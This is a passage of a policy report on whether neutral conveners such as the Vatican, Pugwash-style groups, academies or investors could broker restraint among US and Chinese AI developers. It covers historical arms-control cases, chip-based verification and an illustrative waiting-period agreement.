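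Chinese participants also have to consider their own government. A scientist at a state institute can call for international cooperation in line with official policy, but would take a serious risk by telling foreigners that a Chinese laboratory had hidden a dangerous result. As with Soviet scientists at Pugwash, closeness to the state limits how candid they can be but improves their access to officials. The organisers describe meetings with senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, but no equivalent briefing of the American government, which would also have to be persuaded.

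The dispute over copying makes the companies themselves suspicious. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists accusations of AI theft among the obstacles to cooperation. On 8 September, according to The Next Web, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". In July, according to Reuters, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An American developer that believes the accusation will hesitate to let Chinese experts examine its systems, even to check a promise that both companies want to keep.

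In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues that scientists could reduce this problem. She proposes that researchers from China, the United States and other countries work out which capabilities to test, what evidence to require before release, and how to make independent checks without exposing a model's weights or trade secrets. She accepts that verification cannot remove politics, since somebody still has to decide where to draw the red lines. Her proposal is closer to the seismic experiments in Kazakhstan than another joint statement would be. American and Chinese teams could start by running the same tests on a freely available model and comparing their results, without disclosing secrets.

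Even if the tests were perfect, most of the people who decide whether to delay a model were not at the dialogues. Bowman can explain Anthropic's safety research to Chinese colleagues, but he cannot delay the company's next model. Zhang Peng had more authority when he signed in Beijing, but Zhipu could not have stopped the race between developers by itself.

### China's official position in late 2026

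The Chinese government supports international rules on AI safety but rejects American attempts to preserve a lead. When Amodei's September essay called for cooperation but also supported chip controls, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, as Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. The state security minister had meanwhile called for a system to manage the security risks of AI.

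China has given AI governance a good deal of attention at home. Xi himself opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). The United States sent a working-level representative to another governance meeting that summer, who emphasised adoption and economic growth (Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). However, it is easier for a Chinese president to give a speech than to limit Chinese companies, and "governance" can cover almost any policy.

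The first official AI talks between the United States and China, held in Geneva in May 2024, produced no agreement. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment essay, described the earlier dialogues as failures but argued that new talks could go better because both governments now had reason to fear criminals using either country's AI. The latest models had found software weaknesses that experts had missed for decades, and according to the essay, Chinese models would soon be able to do the same. Trump and Xi agreed to new talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

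They went further in September, when the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official texts from both capitals, which use different names but give the same purpose, to "exchange views on risks and benefits". Neither text mentions slowing AI development. Two days later, China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

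The incident channel resembles the scientists' proposals. In Venice they had asked for incident reporting, and in London for sharing information about cyber threats. But the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had his own reason to want the channel, as he had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent later said that the two countries had launched the dialogue. On 8 December Euronews' *China says it backs global framework for AI safety* (2026) reported that Beijing agreed with calls to keep AI safe and under control. This is agreement on the goal, but China has not said that its developers would slow down if American ones did.

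Supporters of unofficial talks reply that such talks matter most when official ones are weak. The timing supports their argument. The IDAIS scientists met three times between the Geneva talks of May 2024 and the Beijing summit two years later, and they could discuss loss of control in detail while the two governments were barely discussing AI. Former American officials argue in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that official talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese security official could see this as a reason to keep the best-informed scientists at home.

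The scientists can still be useful alongside the new official dialogue. Diplomats who want to report "AI incidents" to each other will first have to define the term, and people who have argued about deceptive models since 2025 could help. Scientists can also ask hypothetical questions that a diplomat might avoid, such as how long Chinese developers would delay a release if American companies accepted the same test. They would need to make clear that the answer was not an official offer, or they could repeat the confusion over inspection numbers that damaged the test-ban talks in 1963.

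## When brokered restraint has held, and how AI development differs

It is too early to know what the dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists will lead to. Older attempts are a better guide to what a broker needs because their outcomes are known. The table compares the main cases and includes an assessment of how good the evidence is that the institution made a difference.

| Rivals | Institution | Task performed | Result | Evidence that it mattered | What else was needed |
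|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union, nuclear tests, 1957–63 | Pugwash | Convening | Treaty that left out underground tests | Weak: the treaty avoided the question scientists had worked on most | Leaders who wanted a ban; detection from abroad |
| US and Soviet Union, 1962–63 | Holy See, through Norman Cousins | Good offices | Archbishop freed; a misunderstanding over inspections eased | Good for the release, uncertain for the treaty | Kennedy's own use of the channel |
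| US, Soviet Union and Cuba, 1962 | Red Cross committee | Verification, agreed but never used | No inspections | None | Trained inspectors, ready in time |
| US and Soviet Union, missile defence, 1964–72 | Pugwash and an offshoot | Convening | Treaty that lasted thirty years | Moderate: Soviet scientists' testimony | Official talks; satellites; high costs |
| Argentina and Chile, 1978–84 | Holy See | Good offices, then mediation | No war; border treaty | Strong: negotiators on both sides agree | A new Argentine government |
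| US and Soviet Union, underground tests, 1986–88 | NRDC and Soviet Academy | Demonstration of verification | Working stations; American tests continued until 1992 | Strong on feasibility, weak on policy | Gorbachev's consent; Congress |
| Armies interested in blinding lasers, 1986–95 | Red Cross committee | Convening, drafting | Ban before wide deployment | Strong on the wording, moderate on the decision | A change of American policy |
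| US and Cuba, 2014 | Holy See | Good offices, witnessing | Diplomatic relations restored | Moderate: both presidents thanked the Pope | A year of official talks |
| States developing autonomous weapons, 2023–26 | Red Cross committee | Public appeals, expert advice | No mandate to negotiate a binding treaty | Weak | Russian and American consent |
| Gene-splicing laboratories, 1974–76 | US National Academy of Sciences | Convening, drafting | Pause observed; safety guidelines | Strong | The main research funder |
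| Laboratories able to edit embryos, since 2015 | National academies | Convening, drafting | One well-documented breach | Moderate | National laws and courts |
| Laboratories working towards mirror life, since 2024 | Groups of scientists, later academies | Convening, drafting | Work reportedly stopped | Moderate, but early | Funders |
| American AI developers, September 2026 | None; the White House convened | Convening | Voluntary accord on audits | Not applicable | Legal permission; agreed limits |
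| Frontier AI developers, 2020–26 | Holy See | Convening, drafting | Principles and a declaration | Weak | Executives with authority to negotiate |
| Chinese and Western AI developers, 2023–26 | IDAIS | Convening, drafting | Five statements | Weak | Both governments; more developers |

The evidence is strongest where an institution wrote the terms or kept hostile governments talking, and weakest where it only brought people together, partly because such meetings leave few records. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, note that many of the relevant documents are still classified. They think Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may also have influenced policy directly. Kubbig (1998) calls the participating scientists icebreakers but also finds limits to what their forum could do.

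### Five conditions and the cases that break them

Restraint has usually held when the rivals wanted a way out of their contest. The early years of the Beagle Channel mediation are an exception. Laudy finds that no settlement was then acceptable to both governments, but the mediation still kept the peace because neither was eager to start a war while the talks lasted. A broker can evidently work with rivals who want to put off a disaster, even if they don't want to settle. The laser ban is another exception, because the United States came to support it only under domestic pressure.

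It also helps if the rivals ask for the broker, or at least accept it. According to *Dispute or Mediator?*, mediations that a third party starts are more likely to fail than those the warring parties propose. John Paul II sent his envoy uninvited, days after Argentina's junta had blocked an agreement to ask for his help. But Chile had put the Vatican at the top of its list of five acceptable mediators, and Argentina had also considered the Pope. In 1962, by contrast, three governments accepted the Red Cross committee as an inspector and then did not need it.

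A third condition is that somebody can define what the rivals must not do. The biologists in 1974 named two types of experiment, and the laser protocol describes a particular kind of weapon. A mediator can sometimes make a dispute easier to define by leaving parts of it out. Samoré kept the Straits of Magellan off the agenda until the last months of the Beagle talks, and the final treaty states that it does not affect either country's rights in Antarctica.

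Heritable genome editing tests this condition, because nobody can measure the "broad societal consensus" that would end the restraint. Restraint has mostly held anyway, probably because the forbidden act, starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, is clear. States also often agree to restraint without specifying when it will end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that set out conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse, though most had rules for a member that wants to leave. AI companies might be less willing than governments to accept an open-ended pause, since investors would want to know when it would end.

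Rivals also find it easier to hold back when they can detect a breach, as they could under the treaties of 1963 and 1972. Restraint can hold without inspectors, as it did under the moratorium on gene splicing and has under the laser protocol. Biologists had little to gain by cheating in secret, and an army that used blinding lasers would leave blinded soldiers as evidence. Detecting a breach is not always enough to end it quickly. American officials knew about the illegal Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk for years before Moscow gave it up.

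Finally, somebody with power usually made the terms binding: the NIH through its grants, a Chinese court through a prison sentence, and Congress through a law. The law that stopped American nuclear tests in October 1992 also required the president to begin negotiating a treaty to ban all tests. That treaty is the best exception, because it has never entered into force, yet von Hippel and colleagues write that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied with it since 1998. Both Trump administrations have accused Russia and China of small tests, but they have produced no evidence against Russia, and the only evidence against China is ambiguous seismic data. The older nuclear powers lost little by stopping because they already had designs that worked, whereas an AI developer that stopped would lose its next product.

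### Why remembered mediations mislead

These cases probably make brokers look more successful than they are, because historians write about dramatic rescues and famous treaties, and seldom about conferences after which nothing happened. Suppose institutions try to broker restraint 100 times and succeed in 10. If historians record nine of the 10 successes and nine of the 90 failures, their readers will conclude that brokers succeed half the time.

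Statistics on mediation in wars are biased in the opposite direction. Rivals who can settle on their own usually do, which leaves mediators with the hardest disputes. A simple comparison of mediated and unmediated disputes can therefore make mediation look useless or even harmful, just as hospitals look dangerous if one ignores how ill the patients were on arrival.

*International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias* (Beber, 2012) argues that potential mediators who are likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to end up mediating it. The argument depends on biased mediators being relatively ineffective. If the argument is right, an institution's eagerness to mediate between AI companies is a poor sign of its ability to do so.

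Selection may also explain why uninvited mediators do worse, since parties who propose mediation may already be close to agreement. *Dispute or Mediator?* adds that directive mediators, who push for an outcome, succeed partly because they build on previous attempts. Whoever is mediating when the parties finally agree may get credit for a predecessor's work. Nobody can yet tell whether the AI meetings of 2026 laid the groundwork for a later agreement or simply failed.

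The cases therefore show what brokers have been able to do, but not how often they have succeeded. The five conditions could easily be wrong, since they are drawn from fifteen hand-picked cases, several of which overlap. The exceptions therefore deserve as much attention as the conditions themselves.

### Companies, money and speed

AI development differs from most of the older contests because both companies and states are racing. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), each company can slow only itself, and the same is true of countries. A broker would need agreement from the companies about what to limit, and from governments that could forbid, require or overrule the limit. There is strong evidence that this makes brokering harder, since the American companies agreed on the aim in September 2026 but still lacked legal permission to agree on terms.

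On the other hand, a government that a broker persuades can bind all its companies at once. *The paradox of state strength* (1995) describes how an international community of disarmament advocates influenced Soviet policy on nuclear tests and missile defence in the 1980s. When the Soviet system opened up after 1989, such advocates became freer to promote their ideas but less able to get them adopted. By analogy, scientists may find it hard to reach China's leaders but easier to get a firm decision from them than from Washington. This is a guess based on one country at an unusual time.

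Money also makes brokering harder, and the evidence for this is strong. *Who Can Say No?* argues that AI investors are betting on speed and cannot recover the money that companies have already spent on building. Restraint has occasionally earned money. At an unofficial workshop in Washington in October 1991, the physicist Thomas Neff suggested to a Soviet deputy minister that Moscow dilute the uranium from its surplus warheads and sell it as fuel for power plants. Von Hippel and colleagues, two of whom helped organise the workshop, report that the resulting deal used up 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, from about 20,000 warheads, and brought in roughly $17 billion. No one has found a buyer who would pay AI developers to forgo a training run.

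The speed of AI development is a further disadvantage for brokers. The Beagle Channel mediation took almost six years, and Cardinal Samoré's patience was one of its strengths. Finke puts the American lead over China in AI at around seven months, and notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four. On that basis he recommends that a country leaving an AI agreement give four months' notice, less than most international agreements require.

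*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the less time a follower that secretly resumed work would need to reach the point where the leader stopped. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years.

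A country with less time to respond to cheating must spend more on monitoring to deter it. In Gan's main example, cooperation lasts about 19 months, after which monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. If both countries continue safety research during the pause and can verify each other's work, the agreement lasts about 25 months.

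Encouragingly, a follower in Gan's model takes 12 months to close a six-month gap, because it learns from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. But a follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan models countries, but the leading American companies are probably closer to this case of equal computing power.

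The figures are illustrative because they rest on assumed national payoffs and inputs from a scenario, and they leave out the risk that inspections would expose secrets. So there is good evidence that speed makes brokering harder, but only weak evidence for any particular number of months. A pause as short as the biologists' seven months would fit well within Gan's limit, but several years of talks during which both sides had to hold back would exceed it.

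### What inspectors could observe

Progress in software is hard to see from outside. In arms control, experts could measure physical objects and check one another's results against objective standards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no equivalent method for detecting a harmful system before it does harm. An agreement could avoid that difficulty by limiting developers' chips, which are physical objects.

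*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) separates three tasks: preventing the use of known chips to break the rules, bringing new chips under control, and finding hidden ones. New chips are the easiest to track because a handful of companies dominate production. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and only one makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. At a known site, inspectors can watch the work and, as a last resort, have the power cut off.

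Finding hidden chips is much harder. A data centre that draws 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, needs cooling equipment large enough to show up in satellite images. In one test, a computer program recognised every data centre above that size and missed every smaller one in the sample. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and an installation of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

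Epoch AI traced about 78 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified data centres housing only 15 percent. It looked only for large sites, so a thorough search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten still estimate that about a million chips are unaccounted for, and they cannot rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Their 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single open analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of relying on searches for rogue data centres.

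Limits on research would be even harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips. Satellites can reliably detect only data centres with at least about 1,250 times that much. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer who cheated would eventually need more chips and become easier to notice.

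Scher considers 28 ways of checking such limits and expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against secret projects. For known companies he favours automated review of their code, which could alert inspectors to a violation without showing them everything else. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that nobody has built a prototype of a more ambitious system, in which a large training run could start only after every party had approved it cryptographically.

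A broker with government backing could therefore probably check whether developers were keeping to a limit on the largest training runs, but it would depend heavily on informants to check a limit on research. Checking will also get harder as developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer chips. Churches and academies have no satellites or chip registers, so they would have to leave most of this work to specialists.

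### The number of rivals and the role of staff

The Beagle Channel dispute had two parties, and Laudy found no other state with a strong enough interest to demand a part in the talks. AI has at least half a dozen leading developers in two countries, and others could join them. Finke thinks members of an agreement could have a legitimate reason to leave if a state outside it came close to building more advanced AI than theirs. More rivals make brokering harder, though the evidence is mixed. The gene-splicing moratorium covered laboratories everywhere and held, but few of them were able to break it. Gan notes that cooperation is easier with few players and high stakes, which would favour a deal between the American and Chinese governments.

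Employees are the one clear advantage that efforts to restrain AI have over most of the older cases. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies did something like signing an open letter for a slower arms race and then going back to work, which a Soviet physicist could not have done. Companies need these people because their skills are rare. Scher estimates that those able to advance frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

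The Pope had followers in both Argentina and Chile when he mediated between them. A scientific academy might find similar support among researchers at rival AI companies, who trained at the same universities and read the same journals. Employees are also well placed to report cheating, and financial rewards can encourage them to do so. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

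So far this advantage is mostly potential. The employees' letter did not threaten to stop work, and it is unclear how much it influenced their chief executives. The advantage also may not last. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, before any international agreement takes effect. A company whose research is mostly automated has fewer people who could refuse to do the work or report it to an inspector.

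### Whether institutions only ratify what rivals already want

A sceptic could accept every success in the table but argue that moral institutions step in when rivals are ready to stop, then take the credit. Much of the record fits this view. The papal letters on Cuba came a year into the talks, Rani doubts that Pugwash was necessary for the missile defence treaty, and even the Beagle Channel settlement came only after Argentina had a new government.

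The usual reply is that an institution can still affect the timing, the terms and the trust between rivals. The evidence is strongest for timing. Alfonsín wanted to settle Argentina's dispute with Chile in 1983, but without the papal envoy in 1978 he would probably have inherited the consequences of a war over it, as well as those of the war with Britain. A broker who prevents a disaster until rivals are willing to settle has done more than approve what they already wanted.

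There is also good evidence that brokers can influence the terms of an agreement. The British arbitrators had to answer the narrow legal question of who owned the islands, but the Vatican could separate ownership of the islands from control of the surrounding sea. Laudy credits this change with eventually making a settlement acceptable to Argentina. On blinding lasers, the Red Cross committee's delegate helped close a loophole that could have exempted many weapons.

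The claim about trust is the least certain. Samoré's private questioning of the two delegations seems to have changed little, and parts of the Pope's confidential 1980 proposal reached the Argentine press within a month. The seismologists relied on instruments instead. Von Hippel and colleagues concluded from their own experience that demonstrations and visits to important sites get far more attention from governments and the public than papers do.

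The sceptic is right that no moral institution in these cases persuaded a government to permanently give up something it still valued highly. How far that matters for AI depends on whether the companies meant what they said in September. If they want to slow down and lack only terms they can trust, a broker would be useful, and Gan's model suggests that it would have to act quickly. If they were mainly trying to look responsible, taking part in brokered talks would help them do that while they continued training their models.

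## Proposals for a neutral convener of AI developers

There is some evidence that the companies would welcome a broker. After the employees' letter of July 2026, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an American advocacy group, told Fortune that the companies wanted the option of slowing down at some point, with support from a third party. In the letter, the employees asked the US government for help. Other writers have suggested the Vatican, a new version of Pugwash, a scientific panel or a group of large investors as the broker.

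### Proposals that name the Vatican

The most detailed proposals for the Vatican concern the United States and China. In a 2025 blog post, Wiaterek first suggests that the Pontifical Academy of Sciences invite leading American and Chinese scientists to a study week on the risks of frontier AI, where they would write a joint report on what each side fears. The Academy held a similar week on disarmament in 2010, before a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Wiaterek accepts that a single meeting might remain symbolic, but it would be cheap, and the Academy's members include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. His membership would be a problem if the Academy later mediated between companies, because the host would have a member from one of the competitors.

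Wiaterek also proposes a regular forum, perhaps every six months, where the scientists could exchange forecasts and build trust. IDAIS has done much of this since 2023, so the Vatican would need to offer something extra, such as access to heads of government. Six months is also a long time between meetings when the American lead over China is only about seven months.

Finally, Pope Leo would host American and Chinese officials while they negotiated a binding agreement. Wiaterek thinks this might look idealistic unless the scientists had met first, and notes that AI companies make many of the key decisions and are partly independent of their governments. Washington and Beijing had no official talks on AI in 2025. They now have their own dialogue and have not asked anyone to host it, so this proposal has lost much of its purpose.

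In June 2026, experts interviewed by National Catholic Register suggested a global summit, Vatican-hosted talks between American and Chinese AI companies, or quiet work by papal diplomats. The talks between companies are the most promising because they would bring together people who can delay a model. A summit would probably produce another declaration like the one from Castel Gandolfo. Quiet diplomacy suits the Holy See, but its diplomats mostly deal with governments, and it has no nuncio in Beijing.

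On his flight home from France in September, Pope Leo XIV said the risks of AI were something "we need to sit down and talk about". According to The Tablet's *Aboard Papal Plane From France, Pope Leo XIV Speaks on AI* (2026), he hoped that political leaders, the heads of AI companies and social organisations could meet, but he did not say who would invite them.

The Trump administration has sent mixed signals about the Church's role in AI. According to Transformer's *Can the Pope spur meaningful action on AI?*, Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" on AI and that he thought the Church was. But he was talking about moral leadership rather than mediation, and in the same interview he worried that China would carry on if the United States paused. The interior secretary, Doug Burgum, dismissed the encyclical, saying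 he had not known that "technology editorialising" was part of being pope, The National (2026) reported.

### A new Pugwash, a scientific panel or an interfaith group

In *AI's Pugwash Moment*, published in 2023, Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former State Department official, and Fadi Chehadé, who used to run the body that coordinates internet addresses, called for a new Pugwash movement. They wanted it to include philosophers, ethicists and humanitarians as well as scientists. They thought AI already had plenty of ethical frameworks, so the movement would focus on getting people to agree on measures and apply them widely. A group that broad might have more public support than the original, but it would find it harder to spend two days on one technical question. They also admit that networks of this kind cannot act quickly, and that AI still needs an institution with the power to make decisions.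 Their example is "a functioning UN Security Council", where the United States and China each have a veto.

The Carnegie Endowment (2023) proposed something less ambitious, an international scientific panel called IPAIS that would at first only establish facts about AI. It would use measures that everyone accepted and help develop new ones where none existed. The panel would not broker anything itself, but it could give a broker an agreed account of what the models can do, much as the Red Cross committee's expert meetings did for the talks on blinding lasers.

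There is no well-known proposal for the committee itself to mediate between AI companies, which is unsurprising given its mandate. Interfaith groups have held discussions but have not taken on that role either. In June 2026 a project of the Future of Life Institute brought leaders of several faiths together with computer scientists in Washington (Vish and Khan, 2026, *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together*). Countries with few Catholics might accept an interfaith host more easily than the Pope. But Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University who has advised the Vatican, told National Catholic Register that no other religion was big enough or had a central authority. An interfaith committee would also take longer to approve a draft, and more people could leak it.

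The venue can be neutral even if the convener is not. *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers from the think tank IAPS, suggests places such as Singapore and Switzerland. It also advises organisers to consider how many participants to replace between meetings, since newcomers add contacts but repeated meetings between the same people strengthen them.

### Doubts about a papal role, and the replies

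Paolo Carozza, an expert in international law who co-chairs Meta's Oversight Board, told National Catholic Register that the chances of a meaningful international agreement on AI looked "very poor". Charles Camosy, a moral theologian, replied in the same article that Pope Leo knows how difficult cooperation will be and calls for it because it is the best option. He added that rivals cooperated during the Cold War. Carozza's estimate may still be right, but even a small chance of success can justify talks that take little effort, unless companies use them as cover for racing. Carozza was also judging agreements between countries, and a short delay that applied only to American companies would be easier to arrange.

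Green considers China the main obstacle. He said the United States was at least willing to listen to the Pope, while China was "absolutely not willing". China expelled the papal envoy in 1951 and has had no formal relations with the Vatican since. The two have argued for decades about who chooses China's Catholic bishops. A 2018 agreement, whose text is secret, gives both a say, but in 2023 the Chinese authorities moved a bishop to Shanghai without Pope Francis's approval. Francis accepted the appointment three months later.

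That dispute suggests two difficulties for a papal mediator. Beijing did not feel bound by its agreement with the Holy See, and the Holy See gave way, presumably to protect Catholics in China. American companies could reasonably fear that China would pressure the mediator in the same way. The Holy See and China also differ in outlook. CEPA, an American think tank, places the encyclical in a Western tradition that values individual dignity and oversight by civil society, whereas China puts state authority above independent oversight.

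The best reply to Green is that China has been willing to discuss AI safety with others. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) discusses a post in which the Chinese state broadcaster suggested two principles for talks with Washington. The two sides should distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and the United States should prove that any rules would be equally effective against its own companies. Scientists from both countries could work on distinguishing threats from competition without involving the Vatican. CEPA goes too far in saying that no institution has seriously tried to prevent a permanent split between Western and Chinese AI, since this is much of what IDAIS has been doing.

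Victor Gaetan, who writes about Vatican diplomacy, told National Catholic Register that he did not expect the encyclical to lead to mediation, "certainly not this year". He saw no evidence that either the United States or China was interested in negotiating restraint, and found it hard to imagine what would make them do so, "short of a disaster". No mediation has followed so far, but he was less accurate about the governments' interest in talking. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reported that Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to set up an AI dialogue.

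In November the two presidents also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is a form of restraint, though the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, insisted that competition would not affect it. Neither country agreed to build AI more slowly. Gaetan's remark about a disaster was perceptive. The attack on Hugging Face came a month later and helped persuade Amodei to call for a slower pace, but it had much less effect on the governments' positions.

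Matthew Sanders runs Longbeard, a company that builds AI products for the Catholic Church. In 2025 he said that a pope who appealed for a halt to AI development would be "wasting his time", because the race was mainly geopolitical (Religion News Service, *Pope Leo is focused on AI*). When AI executives called for a slowdown the following September, he described their warnings as "reasonable" and "overdue" (Christian 2026, *Experts*). He may not have changed his mind, since he welcomed warnings from developers but did not say that a papal appeal would work.

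Sanders may well be right about appeals. Even Brookings' *Pope Leo's moral stance on AI could encourage greater oversight* (2026), which is sympathetic to Leo, calls the effect of his comments on governments and businesses unclear. But the heads of the leading companies already say that development is too fast, so a broker would have to help them agree on terms rather than convince them of this.

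Some people in Silicon Valley reject any papal role in AI. The investor Marc Andreessen posted a meme mocking Leo's request that AI builders "cultivate moral discernment". Transformer reported that the backlash against the meme was unusually large, and Green took it as a sign of a new openness to arguments for slowing down. The philosopher Meghan Sullivan told National Catholic Reporter that at every meeting with major technology companies in the Bay Area, at least half the engineers were familiar with the encyclical. These companies may not be typical, since they agreed to meet a philosopher, and their engineers do not set release dates.

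Attendance by senior people is better evidence. In November 2025, executives from Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI went to the Vatican for a conference on children and AI, according to Transformer. Brian Schmidt, the Nobel laureate who attended the Castel Gandolfo assembly, said the Vatican had gathered people "in a way that arguably would not be possible otherwise" (Religion Watch's *On/File*). The Vatican can evidently bring competitors together, but the executives came to discuss protecting children, which no company opposes in public. They might not come to discuss delaying their products.

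### An illustrative arrangement

This invented example shows how several institutions might divide the work. Five American developers consider a single rule under which each must wait 45 days after a new frontier model's training ends before using it to help build another. The wait is longer than Anthropic's own 14 days and shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law. A convener meets each company separately and then circulates one draft, with lawyers and government observers present. The rule takes effect only when all five have signed. A separate technical body checks compliance, and the rule expires after a year.

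If each company trains three such models a year, and each new model doubles the speed of research, every wait sets the company back about 22 days, which adds up to a little over two months a year. If Chinese developers lost no time, the agreement would use up almost a third of the American lead. That is a serious loss, but a government that feared the risks of automated AI research might accept it for one year.

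The Holy See or professional mediators such as the HD Centre could hold the first confidential meetings. The Holy See would have to show that it was not too close to Anthropic. Christopher Hale, the newsletter writer, told PBS that Anthropic had "played ball" with the Vatican more than any of its competitors. A group that campaigns for a pause would be a poor choice, because each company would expect it to push for the longest delay. The meetings would fail if the convener passed one company's plans to another, which could break antitrust law. The convener could instead ask every company the same written questions about the rule, with a lawyer in the room, and report only the companies' comments on the text.

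To produce the draft, the convener could borrow a method that American mediators used between Egypt and Israel at Camp David in 1978. They asked each side to criticise a single text instead of trading offers, and the text went through 23 versions. A scientific academy would be the best author if it disclosed its members' ties to the companies. The Vatican would be less suitable because Leo also wants to free AI from monopolistic control, and five leading companies are unlikely to sign a text with that aim.

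The draft's definition is the part most likely to fail. Developers train a model in several stages, so a company could declare training finished after the first stage, start the 45 days, and keep improving the model. It could also have the new model write training data for an older one, then use the older one in its research. The academy would need to specify which stage counts as the end and extend the rule to partly trained versions and their output.

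Only the government can supply the observers. Officials from the Justice Department could warn the companies when a clause went too far, and their presence would make it harder for a critic to allege a secret cartel. But a company may be reluctant to admit a safety failure in front of officials who could delay its next model. The observers might therefore have to agree beforehand how they could use what they heard. The government might also send nobody. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he planned to encourage AI, "not rein it in", according to Christian.

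The signing rule removes the danger of going first. A moral institution would be well suited to hold the signatures, since the job requires discretion but no technical skill. Each company would sign privately, and the institution would announce the agreement only once it had all five signatures. If any were missing at the deadline, it would return those it had received without revealing who had signed. The last company to decide could still demand concessions from the others. If each company independently has an 80 percent chance of signing, there is a 33 percent chance that all five sign and a 74 percent chance that at least four do. However, a rule requiring only four signatures would leave the fifth company free to race.

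If a chief executive refused, employees might pressure the company. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, an early project proposal, suggests that researchers make a conditional pledge to pause. They would be taking a personal risk, and the proposal is partly a request for advice on what terms they would accept.

Companies that sign an agreement together may not all comply with it, so the agreement needs a verifier. METR or a government safety institute could examine records of which models a company's researchers had used. The convener should not do this work, even if it hired engineers, because it would have a reason to overlook a violation that might destroy its own agreement. Examining records would miss any project that a company kept off them, so the verifier would depend on employees to report it.

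False accusations could also end the agreement. Five companies with three models each would go through 15 waiting periods in a year. If the verifier had a 5 percent chance of wrongly reporting a violation in each period, the chance of at least one false report would be 54 percent. With a 1 percent error rate, it would be 14 percent. The companies would therefore need a quick way to contest a finding before their rivals were free to stop complying.

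The expiry date would make the agreement easier to sign, because directors could tell investors how long it would last. However, a company would have little to lose by cheating in the final weeks, when its rivals were about to resume anyway. The companies could reduce this temptation by deciding on renewal three months early and excluding any company that broke the rule before it expired. An academy could advise on whether the delay had helped evaluators find dangerous faults, since the companies would have a stake in the answer. If it had not, the rule should probably lapse.

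### Investors, industry bodies and governments as alternatives

Alex Friedman, a co-founder of the data company Novata, doubts that either the Church or governments can set the agenda on AI. In the Irish Examiner's *The Pope has moral power but won't set the global agenda*, he proposes that sovereign wealth funds, public pension funds and endowments, which together manage more than $75 trillion, make access to their money conditional on standards for overseeing AI. An independent non-profit would collect data on their exposure to risky technologies, anonymise it and publish benchmarks. His model is the Insurance Services Office, which American insurers created in 1971 to pool data on losses.

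A threat to withdraw capital would worry an AI company more than criticism from a church. But investors have so far pressed companies to move faster, and a developer could turn to other funds if the large ones refused. Friedman also says his plan carries no antitrust risk because it follows the insurers' model. This is too confident. In 1988 several states sued the Insurance Services Office and a group of insurers for allegedly conspiring to restrict liability cover. Insurers also have a partial antitrust exemption that AI companies lack.

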